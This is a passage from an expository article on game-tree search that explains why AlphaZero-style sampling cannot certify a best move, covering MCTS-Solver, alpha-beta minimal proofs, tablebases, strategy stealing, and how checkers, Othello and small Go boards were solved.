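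They then gave UCT as many positions to examine as minimax needs to find each trap. A losing move should have a value close to −1. In a position with a level-5 trap, UCT valued the trap move at −0.066 and the move it rated highest at −0.056, so it barely distinguished the two. It found level-3 traps when the search started from the position after the blunder. At level 5, the value stayed above −0.15 even with ten times as many positions as minimax needed.

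In the level-5 example, UCT missed a short forced win even though it spent nearly 70 percent of its simulations on positions deeper than that win. It was following longer lines that looked promising.

In a second paper, *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012), Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman tested whether better evaluations would help. They replaced the random playouts with the scoring formula from the program GNU Chess. With 100 simulations, the new version scored 85.5 percent against the old one with 10,000. Yet with 50,000 simulations, it was only about as strong as a two-ply minimax search using the same formula.

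These experiments are old, and AlphaZero's defeat of Stockfish shows that a sampling search can play excellent chess. Unlike UCT, AlphaZero has learned priors, which can lead it to search a refutation early, and its value estimates are much better. The experiments still show that trouble is likely when only one narrow line refutes a move, because an error in the prior matters most there. The Chessformer policy is weaker at longer mates, which suggests that priors become less dependable as forced wins get longer.

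The 2012 paper also measured the effect of a bad start in artificial binary trees of depth 20. One move at the root won by force, but random samples favoured the other, which lost by force. Some searches happened to begin with estimates that ranked the two moves correctly, and others began with the ranking reversed. The table gives the average time to convergence, in simulations:

| Winning plan | Refutation of the other move | Good first estimates | Bad first estimates |
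|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | Shallow | 36 | 148 |
| Shallow | Deep | 560 | 3,800 |
| Deep | Shallow | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Deep | Deep | 30,000 | 33,000 |

Bad first estimates hurt the search most when a quick win was available and the flaw in the tempting move lay deep in the tree. The search then spent a long time in the wrong part of the tree before reaching the flaw, and the misleading results stayed in its averages. When the winning plan was deep, the search took so long to find it that the bad first estimates made little difference. UCT had no learned prior in this test, but a misleading prior would probably have a similar effect, since it also directs early visits to the wrong move.

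### Proven results inside the search

One way to obtain a guarantee is to keep exact results apart from estimates. Winands, Björnsson and Saito (2008) did this in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search Solver*, which introduced the method now called MCTS-Solver. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program marks the final position as a proven win or loss and passes the mark up the tree by the rules of minimax:

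- If any move leads to a position that is a proven loss for the opponent, the current position is a proven win.
- If every legal move leads to a position that is a proven win for the opponent, the current position is a proven loss.
- Otherwise, the position remains unproven and keeps its estimated value.

In the earlier example, White's move allows 30 replies and only one wins for Black. If that reply was checkmate, a solver would reject White's move after visiting the reply once.

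Winands and colleagues tested the method on Lines of Action, a board game in which each player tries to connect all their pieces into one group. Like chess, it can end suddenly. Winands and Björnsson say the winning line in such games is often narrow, so ordinary averages may not approach the true value soon enough to prevent a mistake.

*Monte Carlo Game Solver* (Cazenave, 2020) notes that the method has since been extended to games with more than two results, which chess needs because of draws. It also describes two drawbacks. The program has to keep a large tree in memory, and every simulation has to descend from the root through positions the program has already visited many times.

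A solver can also guide the search towards lines that it may soon prove. *Proof Number Based Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2023) combines MCTS with proof numbers, which estimate how much work a proof still requires. The program won up to 96.2 percent of its games against plain UCT at Lines of Action. That figure measures playing strength, and most moves in those games may still have been based on estimates rather than proofs.

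A solver's mark is a proof, whatever the network's estimate. A move marked as a win is a best move. The program can discard a move marked as a loss unless every other move loses too. But a solver cannot begin until simulations reach finished games or positions with known results. In the opening and middlegame, the tree may have no marks near the root, and AlphaZero's choice still rests on estimates.

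### Statistical stopping rules

The other way to obtain a guarantee is to accept a small, stated probability of error. The program then runs until it has enough samples to answer with that level of confidence, rather than stopping after a fixed time.

Nameki, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) developed a rule of this kind in *An Efficient Algorithm for Thresholding Monte Carlo Tree Search*. The program receives a fixed tree and a threshold, and must decide whether the root's value is at least as high as the threshold. Each leaf has an unknown average payoff, which the program can estimate only by drawing random samples. The rule ensures that the probability of stopping with a wrong answer is at most δ, which the user chooses in advance.

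The program measures the evidence at each leaf, which grows with the number of samples and with the distance between their average and the threshold. It then combines this evidence up the tree. To show that the root is above the threshold, the program must show that every reply by the opponent leaves the player above it, so an opponent's position has only as much evidence as the reply with the least evidence. At the player's own positions, one good move is enough, and evidence for several good moves adds up. The program stops when the evidence at the root passes a limit that depends on the number of leaves, the number of samples and δ.

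The number of samples needed depends mainly on how close the decision is. Suppose the tree is a single leaf that returns 1 or 0, the threshold is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. If the true average is 0.7, the theoretical minimum is roughly 36 samples. If it is 0.55, the minimum rises to about 600. These figures come from a formula that becomes exact only for very small δ, but they show why separating two moves of nearly equal value takes so many samples.

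As δ becomes small, the number of samples that Nameki and colleagues' method needs approaches the theoretical minimum. In their experiments, it needed several times fewer samples than the standard version. They also adapted the method to finding a good next move, which is closer to what a game-playing program has to do.

The guarantee applies only to the tree that the program received, so it doesn't account for strong moves beyond that tree. It also assumes that the average of the samples at a leaf is the leaf's true value.

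In a game, the samples would typically come from random playouts, and their average can differ greatly from the result of perfect play. In the minimax example from the first section, only one of Black's four replies refutes move A. If the tree ended after that move and the samples came from random replies, their average would be +0.5. Move A would still lose, even though the rule could be used to confirm with 99.9 percent confidence that this average is above zero.

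A rule of this kind would have little to measure in AlphaZero. The network gives the same value every time it evaluates the same position, so evaluating it again adds no information. In a fixed tree, one evaluation per leaf removes all the sampling error, and the remaining error comes from the network.

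## What it takes to prove that a move is best

A proof that a move is best has to hold for the game itself, however the network rates the move. A common argument concludes that only an examination of the whole game tree could provide such a proof:

1. A move's value depends on how the game can end after it.
2. The number of possible endings grows as b^d.
3. A search reaches only a tiny fraction of these endings.
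4. An ending that the search has not reached could change the verdict.
5. Therefore only full enumeration can certify a best move.

The first premise follows from the definition of game-theoretic value, and the second is roughly right for the number of lines. The third is also true. A tree with b = 35 and d = 80 has about 10^123 leaves, and AlphaZero examines 4.8 million positions in a minute. Even if every one of those positions were a finished game, the search would reach only about one ending in 10^117.

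The fourth premise is true of some unseen endings and false of others. Suppose White has 35 legal moves and one of them gives checkmate. No result is better than a win, so that single ending proves the move is best. The other 34 moves may lead to more than 10^120 endings, but none of them can change that. The conclusion therefore doesn't follow, because a tiny share of the endings can be enough to prove a move best if they are the right ones.

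### How alpha-beta skips branches

Alpha-beta pruning applies this idea throughout the tree. According to Plaat's *Research & Re-search* (1996), several people seem to have invented it independently, and programmers have used it since the late 1950s.

In the minimax example from the first section, White has moves A, B and C, and Black has four replies to each, which makes twelve endings. Suppose a program starts with B. It looks at all four replies, finds the results 0, +1, 0 and 0, and gives B the value 0. It then turns to C, where Black's first reply gives −1. Whatever the other three replies lead to, C cannot be worth more than −1, because Black can choose the first one. B already guarantees White 0, so the program skips C's other three replies, which is called a cutoff.

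Move A also loses, but only to Black's fourth reply. If the program checks the replies in order, it has to look at all four, for a total of nine endings. If it checks the fourth reply first, it can skip the other three, and the total falls to six.

The method also works with scores. In an example from Hsu's lecture notes, *Alpha-Beta Pruning* (2025), the first player already has a move worth 15. The opponent's first reply to an alternative move gives 10, so that alternative is worth at most 10 and the program can drop it. Alpha-beta pruning is named after two limits the program keeps while it searches. Alpha is the best result the first player has secured so far, and beta is the best the opponent has secured.

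These limits also apply deeper in the tree. If the first player has secured 15 at the root, and the opponent can hold the result to 7 in a position three plies down, the program can skip the opponent's other moves in that position. Hsu calls this a deep cutoff.

Alpha-beta always gives the root the same value as full minimax. In a chess program, however, most leaves are unfinished positions with estimated scores. A cutoff then proves only that the skipped branch could not change the result of that limited search, and nothing about the game beyond the point where the search stopped.

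### The smallest proof in a uniform tree

How much alpha-beta can skip depends on the order in which it tries the moves. Knuth and Moore (1975), in *An analysis of alpha-beta pruning*, worked out the best case for a uniform tree, in which every position has b moves and every line lasts d plies. With perfect ordering, alpha-beta examines

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

leaves, where the two kinds of bracket round d/2 up and down. With b = 3 and d = 4, this is 9 + 9 − 1 = 17 leaves out of 81.

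Plaat explains the formula in terms of strategies. A strategy for White contains one move for White at each turn and every possible reply by Black. Over four plies, with three moves available at each turn, it has 1 × 3 × 1 × 3 = 9 leaves. If none of these leaves is worth less than v to White, the root is worth at least v. A strategy for Black contains every move by White and one reply to each, which also gives nine leaves. If none of those is worth more than v to White, the root is worth at most v. Together, the two strategies prove that the root is worth exactly v.

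The two strategies share one leaf, because only one game results when White follows the first and Black follows the second. The formula subtracts 1 so that this leaf isn't counted twice.

Numbering the moves in each position, starting with the best, also shows which lines the proof includes. Hsu shows that alpha-beta examines a line if White plays move 1 at every turn or if Black does. In the 64 lines it skips, both players depart from move 1 at some point. If White departs from move 1, one good answer by Black is enough to show that White gains nothing, so Black's other answers don't matter.

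No other method can use fewer leaves if it can learn a leaf's result only by looking at it. Suppose a program has concluded that White can get at least v, but every strategy for White includes a leaf that the program has not examined or one worth less than v. If all the unexamined leaves were losses for White, no strategy would guarantee v, and the conclusion would be wrong. The examined leaves must therefore include a complete strategy for White and, by the same reasoning, a complete strategy for Black.

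In *Minimum Proof Graphs and Fastest-Cut-First Search Heuristics*, Furtak and Buro describe Knuth and Moore's number as both necessary and sufficient. A related theorem covers trees of any shape. For any algorithm that finds the correct value of a tree, there is an ordering of the moves with which alpha-beta examines only leaves that the other algorithm also examines.

These results make the fourth premise precise. Unseen endings could change the root's value unless the endings already seen include a sufficient strategy for each player.

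The minimum is roughly the square root of the full number of leaves:

| Tree | All leaves | Smallest proof of the value |
|---|---|---|
| b = 3, d = 4 | 81 | 17 |
| Chess-sized: b = 35, d = 80 | 10^123 | 10^62 |
| Go-sized: b = 250, d = 150 | 10^360 | 10^180 |

In the chess-sized tree, the smallest proof examines only about one leaf in 10^61, far short of full enumeration. But at AlphaZero's speed, examining those 10^62 leaves would still take more than 10^49 years. In a minute, AlphaZero could search enough leaves for a proof eight plies deep, which needs about 3 million if the moves are perfectly ordered. A proof nine plies deep would need 54 million.

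Poor move ordering makes the proof much larger. Hsu reports an analysis in which alpha-beta's average-case effective branching factor is about b^0.75. For b = 35, that is about 14, which gives about 10^93 leaves over 80 plies.

### Why a perfect policy cannot go lower

The figure of 10^62 already assumes perfect move ordering. A policy that always ranked the best move first would let alpha-beta reach that minimum in a uniform tree, but not go below it.

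On each of the prover's turns, a proof needs only one good move, which a perfect policy can supply, but on each of the opponent's turns it must cover all 35 replies. It must cover even a reply with a prior of 0.0001, because the opponent is free to play it.

If the policy narrowed the choice to three moves at every turn for both sides, as in the earlier calculation, 80 plies would give 3^80, or about 10^38, lines. Those lines may be the ones most worth examining before choosing a move, but examining them all would not prove the move best, because they leave out 32 of the opponent's 35 replies at every turn.

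Conventional programs had come close to alpha-beta's best case long before AlphaZero. Plaat, Schaeffer and colleagues (1994), in *Nearly Optimal Minimax Tree Search?*, tested strong programs for chess, checkers and Othello on 20 positions each. In deeply searched positions, the first move tried caused more than 90 percent of the cutoffs. They also quote measurements for four chess programs, whose searches were 1.2 to 2.2 times as large as the usual estimate of the minimum. Perfect move ordering would have made those searches at most about twice as fast.

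Real trees are not uniform, so when two moves are both good enough for a cutoff, one may need a much smaller proof. A policy can also help by ranking that move first. In chess, a series of checks leaves the opponent few legal replies, so the tree below it is narrower than the tree below a quiet move that keeps a small advantage.

Furtak and Buro prove that, in a simplified version of alpha-beta, the program should try moves in increasing order of S/P, where S is the expected size of the search below a move and P is the probability that the move causes a cutoff. Suppose move A has a 90 percent chance of causing a cutoff and requires searching 900 positions, while move B has a 50 percent chance and requires searching 100. The program searches 910 positions on average if it starts with A, and 550 if it starts with B. The move most likely to cause a cutoff is therefore not always the best one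 to try first. Still, Cazenave found that ordering moves with a learned policy greatly sped up exact solvers.

### Winning, drawing and losing moves

Proving that a move is best differs slightly from finding the value of a position, and the proof required depends on the result. Furtak and Buro distinguish between proving that a player can get at least a given score and proving the exact value.

To prove that a winning move is best, it is enough to show that White has a winning answer to every reply. White's other moves don't need to be examined, because none of them can be better than a win.

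To prove that a drawing move is best for White, we must show that White has a strategy that at least draws after the move, and that Black has a strategy that at least draws against each alternative. Otherwise, one of the alternatives might win. We don't have to show that the move itself doesn't win, because a winning move would also be best.

In a lost position, showing that every other move loses is enough to prove that a move is best, because no result is worse than a loss.

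The number of leaves in each proof follows from counting strategies as before:

| Result of the move | What the proof must show | Leaves, b = 3, d = 4 | Leaves, b = 35, d = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win | The move wins | 9 | 6 × 10^61 |
| Draw | The move at least draws, and no alternative wins | 9 + 6 = 15 | 1.1 × 10^62 |
| Loss | Every alternative loses | 6 | 6 × 10^61 |

The difference is only a factor of about two because the table assumes that every line lasts 80 plies. In real chess, it can be far larger. To prove a mate in two, White needs one first move and a mating move against each of Black's replies. Black has at most a few dozen replies, so a few dozen endings are enough for the proof. A draw rarely has such a short proof, because the proof must include a refutation of every attempt to win with another move, however long the attempt can last.

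In DeepMind's 1,000-game match, AlphaZero and Stockfish drew 839 games. This suggests but doesn't prove that strong programs spend much of their time in positions where the best moves only draw, so proving those moves best would require the longer proof.

### Positions reached by several routes

The formula counts a position once for each order of moves that reaches it. If a program merges these duplicates, the minimal tree becomes a smaller minimal graph.

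Plaat and colleagues measured the saving in three stages. First, they ran an ordinary search and stored the best move in each position. They then repeated the search with those moves first, which gave a nearly perfect ordering and the size of the minimal tree. Finally, they ran it again and let the program reuse results whenever two lines of play reached the same position. This reuse made the tree four times smaller in chess, at a depth of nine plies, and nine times smaller in checkers, at 15 plies. Othello gained less because a move there can change many discs, so the same moves in a different order often lead to a different position.

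The graph Plaat and colleagues measured could still have been smaller, because alpha-beta stops at the first move that causes a cutoff, even if another would have needed less work. They estimated the effect by trying every cutoff move in shallow searches without merging. Choosing the one that needed the least work reduced the tree by a factor of 1.16 in chess, 1.5 in Othello and between 4 and 5 in checkers. Checkers gained most because a player who can capture must do so, which makes some branches very narrow.

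Furtak and Buro's method finds the smallest possible proof in time proportional to the size of the tree, provided that no lines of play merge. When lines do merge, a larger proof of one part can make the whole proof smaller because it can be reused elsewhere, so the program cannot choose the proof of each part separately. Furtak and Buro prove that finding the smallest proof is then NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves the problem efficiently in every case.

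Merging identical positions greatly lowers the chess estimate. There are about 4.8 × 10^44 legal chess positions, and keeping the fifty-move count with each one multiplies that number by at most about a hundred. A proof that never repeats work would therefore need far fewer entries than the 10^62 leaves of the uniform proof. Cutoffs would reduce the number further, but the size of that reduction is unknown because no formula like Knuth and Moore's covers an irregular graph.

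### Working backwards from the end

A tablebase reaches exact results without searching forward at all. For an ending with few pieces, such as king and rook against king, a program can build one as follows:

1. List every arrangement of the pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. Mark every checkmate as a loss for the player to move.
3. Mark further wins and losses by the same rules as MCTS-Solver, using the positions already marked.
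4. Repeat step 3 until no new marks appear. The remaining positions are draws.

A capture or promotion leads to a different set of pieces, so the program has to finish the tablebases for those sets first. If Black captures the rook, for example, only the kings remain and the game is a draw.

Unlike MCTS-Solver, a tablebase applies these rules to every position in the ending, including those no sensible player would reach, and every entry is a proof. Three pieces can stand on the board in 64 × 63 × 62 ways, or about 500,000 positions with either side to move, though some of these are illegal. The longest forced win with a rook takes 16 moves. A forward search of that length would examine the same positions repeatedly, while the tablebase examines each one only once per pass.

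This is a kind of full enumeration, but of positions instead of lines. It scales poorly because each additional piece multiplies the number of positions by about 60. A single combination of seven different pieces has about six trillion positions.

Tablebases also shorten forward proofs, because a line can stop as soon as it reaches a position in the table. If this removed the last 20 plies from every line in the uniform chess tree, the smallest proof would fall from 10^62 leaves to about 4 × 10^46.

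Symmetry reduces the work by a smaller, fixed factor. In an ending without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change the result, so the table needs to store only about one position in eight. If there are pawns, only the left–right reflection preserves the result, because pawns move in one direction. On an empty 19 by 19 Go board, symmetry reduces the 361 first moves to 55 different ones, but a few stones are usually enough to break the symmetry. Dividing Go's 2.1 × 10^170 legal positions by eight would still leave more than 10^169.

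### Splitting a position into independent parts

A much larger saving is possible when a position consists of parts that do not affect one another. In Nim, each pile is a separate game. Suppose the piles contain 3, 4 and 5 matches and the player who takes the last match wins. In binary, the sizes are 011, 100 and 101. A player who leaves an even number of 1s in every column can always win. Reducing the first pile from 3 to 1 does this, so it is a best move, and the proof requires no search.

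Late in a game of Go, walls of safe stones can similarly divide the board into separate areas. The players alternate turns, but either can reply in a different area, so one player may make two moves in a row in the same area. The analysis of an area therefore has to cover moves by either player at every stage.

This still takes much less computation than searching the whole board. Suppose there are four areas with four empty points each. Ignoring captures and illegal moves, players can fill the 16 points in 16! orders, or about 2 × 10^13. One area can be filled in 4! orders, and either player may make each of the four moves, which gives 2^4 × 4! = 384 sequences. Analyzing the areas separately means adding their sequences instead of multiplying them, so the total for all four is 1,536.

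The method then has to combine the local results. Husna and Müller (2025), in *Analysing KataGo*, describe a solver that first identifies the safe stones and territory, then finds the independent areas and works out a value for each. Each value has to describe what happens when either player moves first, so it is not a single score. The solver uses these values to calculate each move's incentive, which measures how much the move improves the position.

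Incentives are only partially ordered, so some pairs cannot be ranked. If one incentive dominates all the others, its move is optimal, and the solver can play it without further search. If two or more incentives cannot be ranked against each other, the solver runs a minimax search, but only among their moves.

Of the 497 positions in the two collections that Husna and Müller divided in this way, 470 had a single dominating incentive. They generated these positions from puzzles designed for this theory, so the proportion is weak evidence about ordinary games.

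In *Decomposition Search*, Müller (1999) reported that alpha-beta became impractical in Go endgames with about 15 moves left, while decomposition solved endgames with solutions more than 60 moves long. But decomposition needs a board that safe stones have already divided into independent parts. The opening and middlegame have no such parts, because a fight in one corner can affect stones far away.

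### Proofs that do not name a move

Shannon's argument about chess with passing establishes a result without examining any lines. A similar argument settles the result of Hex, which two players play on a board of hexagons. They take turns filling in hexagons with their own colours, and each tries to connect their own pair of opposite sides. When the board is full, exactly one player has connected their sides, so there are no draws.

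The mathematician John Nash proved that the first player can force a win in Hex. *Playing Games with Algorithms* (Demaine and Hearn, 2001) uses his proof as an example of strategy stealing. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could fill in any hexagon, ignore it, and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra hexagon never hurts, so the first player would win too. Both players cannot win, so the second player has no winning strategy. Since Hex has no draws, the first player must have one.

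The proof works for a board of any size. It establishes the value of the starting position but doesn't show which first move wins.

In some games, finding the move is extremely hard even when strategy stealing proves that it exists. Bodwin and Grossman (2019), in *Strategy-Stealing is Non-Constructive*, proved this for a wider class of games that includes Hex. They start with a partly filled Hex board, Red to move, and the question of who wins. They then construct a new game with two copies of the board and two extra tokens, r and b. A player can win in any of three ways:

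- by taking both tokens;
- by taking r and completing Red's connection on at least one copy;
- by taking b and completing Blue's connection on both copies.

The new game has the same winning conditions for both players and no draws, so strategy stealing proves that the first player wins. Bodwin and Grossman show that taking b is a winning first move exactly when Blue wins on the original board. Anyone who could find a winning first move in the new game would therefore know who wins on the original board.

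Deciding the winner of a partly filled Hex board is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding a winning move in the wider class of games is therefore at least as hard. The result doesn't show that an empty Hex board is this difficult, because a particular game can be easier than the class it belongs to.

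Symmetry sometimes lets us identify a best move without examining any of the game's endings. Bodwin and Grossman mention a game in which players claim the lines connecting every pair of points in a set. The first player to own every line within some group of k points wins. At the start, all the lines are equivalent, so every first move has the same value and is therefore a best move.

### What EXPTIME-completeness says about chess and Go

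People also often cite complexity theory to claim that perfect chess is impossible. The theory describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets larger. Since an ordinary chessboard has a fixed size, researchers study generalised chess, which uses an n by n board and more pieces. The problem is to decide, for any position on such a board, whether a given player can force a win.

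Demaine and Hearn list chess, checkers and Go as EXPTIME-complete. This means that an algorithm can solve the problem in exponential time, for instance by working backwards through all the positions as a tablebase does, but no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time. They point out that this lower bound is one of the few in complexity theory that don't depend on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP.

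The difficulty of proving a move best depends partly on how long games can last. If the maximum number of moves grows only polynomially with the size of the board, a program can explore one line at a time and remember only that line, so it needs only polynomial memory, though it may need exponential time. Many such games, including Othello, are PSPACE-complete, and nobody has proved that they need exponential time. The EXPTIME results for chess and Go rely on games that can last exponentially long, which requires leaving out the fifty-move rule in chess and using the Japanese rule on repeated captures in Go.

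The theorem therefore rules out a fast method, like the binary test for Nim, that works for every position on every size of board. It does not estimate how hard the 8 by 8 game or the 19 by 19 game is. Each has a finite number of positions, so a program that stored all the answers would take no longer for one position than for another, but finding those answers is difficult. The theorem also concerns only the worst case, so some positions can still be easy on boards of any size, such as a mate in one.

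Proving a move best in chess or Go is hard in practice because the proofs that known methods require are so large. The uniform-tree figures are only illustrations, but no known method makes a proof practical for a typical opening or middlegame position.

### The corrected claim

To prove that a move is best, a program must account for every reply by the opponent, either with a specific answer or with a general argument such as symmetry. It does not have to enumerate the game tree. If the move only draws, the program must also prove that no alternative wins.

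AlphaZero's search normally provides neither, because it leaves some of the opponent's replies unexplored and only estimates the results of most others.

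## Games that have been solved, and how a learned policy helps

Researchers have solved several whole games, and their proofs show how much of a game tree a real proof has to cover. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) use three terms from Allis's thesis for the degrees of solution:

| Degree | What the solution provides | Where it certifies a best move |
|---|---|---|
| Ultra-weak | The value of the starting position | Usually nowhere |
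| Weak | That value, and a strategy that secures it from the start | In positions the strategy can reach, until the opponent makes a mistake |
| Strong | The value of every position | Everywhere |

Nash's argument for Hex is an ultra-weak solution, because it shows that the first player wins but not how.

If the starting position is a draw, a weak solution provides a strategy that guarantees at least a draw, but its moves are not always the best ones. When the opponent blunders into a lost position, the strategy's next move may only draw even though another move would win. This cannot happen if the starting position is a win for the player using the strategy, because every move of the strategy keeps the win.

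### Checkers

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 possible positions. Schaeffer and his team at the University of Alberta weakly solved it by working forward from the starting position and backward from the endgames, proving that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw.

The checkers proof used databases, built backward from the end of the game, that give the exact result of every position with ten pieces or fewer. They hold 39 trillion positions in 237 gigabytes. Captures are compulsory in checkers, so pieces disappear quickly and lines of play soon reach the databases.

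From the start, a program called the manager stored the growing proof and used proof numbers to choose which positions to examine next. It sent these positions to other computers, which first ran an alpha-beta search with Chinook, a checkers program stronger than any human player. If that search proved nothing in 15 seconds, a second program spent 100 seconds searching for a proof.

When both failed, the manager used Chinook's estimate to decide what to do next. It first completed a provisional proof by treating fairly high estimates as wins and fairly low ones as losses. It then raised the threshold in steps until only real wins and losses counted, so the finished proof does not depend on the estimates.

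The team had to solve only 19 of the roughly 300 possible three-ply openings. Black moves first and has seven legal moves. For one of them, 09-13, the proof covers all seven White replies and shows that Black can at least draw against each, which accounts for seven openings. For each of the other six, the proof needs only one White reply that stops Black from winning. After five of these replies Black has only one legal move, a capture, and after the sixth Black has seven, which adds the other 12 openings.

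Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that the forward search examined about 10^14 positions. The longest line they analysed was 154 plies. The project began in 1989, stopped in 1996 and resumed in 2001. It used more than 200 processors at its peak and an average of 50 computers in the final year.

Neither the databases nor the search would have been practical alone. Databases for the whole game would need 5 × 10^20 entries. Even on optimistic assumptions, a perfectly ordered alpha-beta search without databases would examine about 10^21 positions.

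The proof shows that 09-13 is a best first move for Black. It also shows that Black's other six first moves do not win, but not whether they draw or lose. Most positions with more than ten pieces have no proven value. If a player makes a losing mistake, the proof may not show the opponent how to win.

### Othello

In Othello, players place discs on an 8 by 8 board and turn over any opposing discs caught in a line between two of their own. The game has about 10^28 possible positions. In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) used a supercomputer to prove that the game ends in a draw if both players play perfectly.

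He first listed the 2,958,551 positions that can arise after ten moves, when 50 squares are empty. He counted rotations and reflections as the same position and left out positions where the player to move has to pass. Edax, a strong Othello program, spent ten seconds estimating the value of each. He then picked 2,587 positions whose predicted results, if correct, would together prove that the game is a draw.

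To check these predictions, Takizawa continued to positions with 36 empty squares and had a modified version of Edax solve them exactly by alpha-beta search. When a result contradicted an estimate, his program calculated which additional positions the proof needed. Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions, searching 1.5 × 10^18 positions in total. At the speed he reports, this would take a single 3-gigahertz processor core about 1,300 years.

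Much of this effort went into positions that Edax already rated as clearly won for one side. A program choosing a move could reasonably skip them, but even a lopsided estimate does not prove who wins. Some of these positions took a long time to solve. Takizawa thinks this may be because Edax's estimates are inaccurate for positions that rarely occur in real games.

Edax normally uses selective pruning, which can discard the right move. Its developer explained in a forum thread that Edax turns this pruning off when it solves a position exactly, and he approved the changes to the code after reading them (Delorme, 2023, in *Othello is solved (weakly)*).

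This is only a weak solution. Takizawa's player looks up stored results until 36 squares are empty, then uses Edax to calculate the rest during the game, which takes a lot of computation in some positions. The player never loses, but it may not take full advantage of an opponent's blunder. Takizawa suggests the term "semi-strong" for a solution that would always play the best move after a blunder, and leaves finding one for future work.

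### How much of a game a proof covers

Both proofs examined a tiny part of the game:

| Game | Possible positions | Positions searched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | about 10^14 | 1 in 5 million |
| Othello | about 10^28 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1 in 7 billion |

The shares are approximate. Including the database positions raises the checkers share to about 1 in 3.6 million, while counting each searched position only once would lower both shares.

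The Othello proof was also far smaller than the formula for a uniform tree predicts. With ten legal moves per position and games of 58 plies, even perfectly ordered alpha-beta would examine about 2 × 10^29 leaves, roughly a hundred billion times as many positions as Takizawa searched. Proofs for real games can be much smaller because different move sequences can reach the same position and some positions have few legal moves.

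The number of positions is a poor guide to the size of a proof. Gardner's minichess is played on a 5 by 5 board, and each side has a king, queen, rook, bishop, knight and five pawns. It has about 9 × 10^18 legal positions, and checkers has only about 55 times as many. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (Mhalla and Prost, 2013) gives a proof, short enough to fit in a brief paper and found mostly on ordinary laptops, that the game is a draw. The pawns soon block each other or come off the board, and most departures from the main lines lose quickly.

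Mhalla and Prost say that a person can check the whole proof. This is plausible for the main lines, many of which end in blocked positions where neither side can make progress. The side lines are harder to check because a modified version of Stockfish found the forced mates that refute them, and one of these mates takes 47 moves. Stockfish's evaluations could not have replaced the mates, since it rated some drawn positions as high as +6, normally a decisive advantage.

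### Forcing moves and the branching factor

The branching factor does not predict which games researchers can solve. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, provide some of the clearest examples. They solved small Go boards under a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board. Including the option to pass, these are the largest numbers of moves available on some of the boards, alongside other games:

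| Game | Legal moves | Weakly solved? |
|---|---|---|
| Go-moku | up to 225 | Yes |
| Go, 6 by 6 | up to 37 | No |
| Chess | about 35 on average | No |
| Go, 5 by 6 | up to 31 | Yes |
| Go, a single row of 19 points | up to 20 | No |
| Othello | about 10 on average | Yes |

Go-moku has more possible moves per turn than any other game in the table, but an attacker can make most of the defender's moves irrelevant. A row of four with an open end forces the defender to block at once. A row of three with enough space on both sides leaves only a few sensible replies, apart from counter-threats. The attacker wins by creating two threats that no single move can stop. Threat-space search looks for sequences of threats that lead to such a position, and it skips replies that ignore a threat because they lose.

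Threats make a proof much smaller by limiting the opponent's replies. In a 30-ply go-moku game, a proof that the first player wins has to answer 15 replies in a row. The proof would have about 10^35 lines if every legal reply needed a separate answer, but only 3^15, or about 14 million, if every move by the first player were a threat that left three replies. A real proof falls somewhere in between, because the opening moves are not yet threats.

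Forced moves also explain why researchers have solved losing chess but not chess. Losing chess uses the same board and pieces, but captures are compulsory and each player aims to lose all their pieces. A 2016 computer proof showed that White can force a win by first moving the king's pawn one square forward.

Single-row Go is hard for a different reason. Its games consist largely of captures and recaptures, and whether a recapture is legal depends on which positions have already occurred. The solver therefore has to search the same position again for each history. In one proof on a row of 12 points, Kharma and Schintke's program made 1.53 billion searches of 163,000 different positions. A row of 18 points took several times as much work as the 5 by 6 board, although it has 12 fewer points.

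### Training a network to find short proofs

AlphaZero's network can guide a search for a proof, but its training is not ideal for this. *Game Solving with Online Fine-Tuning* (Wu, Guei and colleagues, 2023) describes two problems.

AlphaZero does not favor a quick win over a slow one. Suppose one move has a value of 0.99, but proving that it wins would require examining ten million positions, while another has a value of 0.95 and would require only ten thousand. There is good reason to play the first move in a game, but a program searching for a proof should examine the second.

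AlphaZero also learns mainly from games in which both sides play well, whereas a proof must cover every bad move too. Most positions in a proof are therefore unlike those in training, and the network can be badly wrong about them. In Go, adding two meaningless stones to a position has produced completely incorrect evaluations.

The Proof Cost Network addresses the first problem. It keeps AlphaZero's self-play training but predicts the logarithm of the number of positions needed to solve the current one, instead of the expected result. The search then favors winning moves with small predicted proofs and, on the opponent's turns, replies that make the proof larger.

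A program that predicts proof size still needs to know whether a move is likely to win. In *Expected Work Search*, Randall, Müller and colleagues (2024) estimate the two separately. Their program orders moves by the expected work divided by the probability of success, as in Furtak and Buro's rule. On 600 positions from 6 by 6 Go, it took an average of 2.3 seconds per position, compared with nearly 20 seconds when they removed either estimate. The estimates came from random playouts, so the experiment supports combining the two but does not test a neural network.

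### Killall-Go on a 7 by 7 board

Killall-Go is a version of Go in which Black starts with two stones and has to capture every White stone. White wins by making a single group safe. Go experts generally believe that White wins on a 7 by 7 board, but nobody has published a complete proof.

Wu and colleagues built a solver with a manager and several workers, much like the one for checkers. The manager runs a tree search guided by PUCT and a Proof Cost Network, and marks proven results the way MCTS-Solver does. When the network predicts that a position needs only a small proof, the manager sends it to a worker. If the worker fails, the manager expands the position and continues.

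Their main addition was to keep training the network during the proof. A separate program plays practice games from positions the manager recently reached and supplies an updated network about every two minutes. The network may become less accurate on positions from earlier parts of the proof, but this does no harm because the manager has already stored the results for those positions.

The test covered 16 openings, each three moves long. With continuous training, the solver examined 13.5 billion positions, or 21.69 percent of the 62.1 billion it needed with a fixed network. The total time fell from 11.8 days to 2.8 days on the same number of graphics processors. The gains were generally larger on the harder openings, and the three easiest took slightly longer than with a fixed network.

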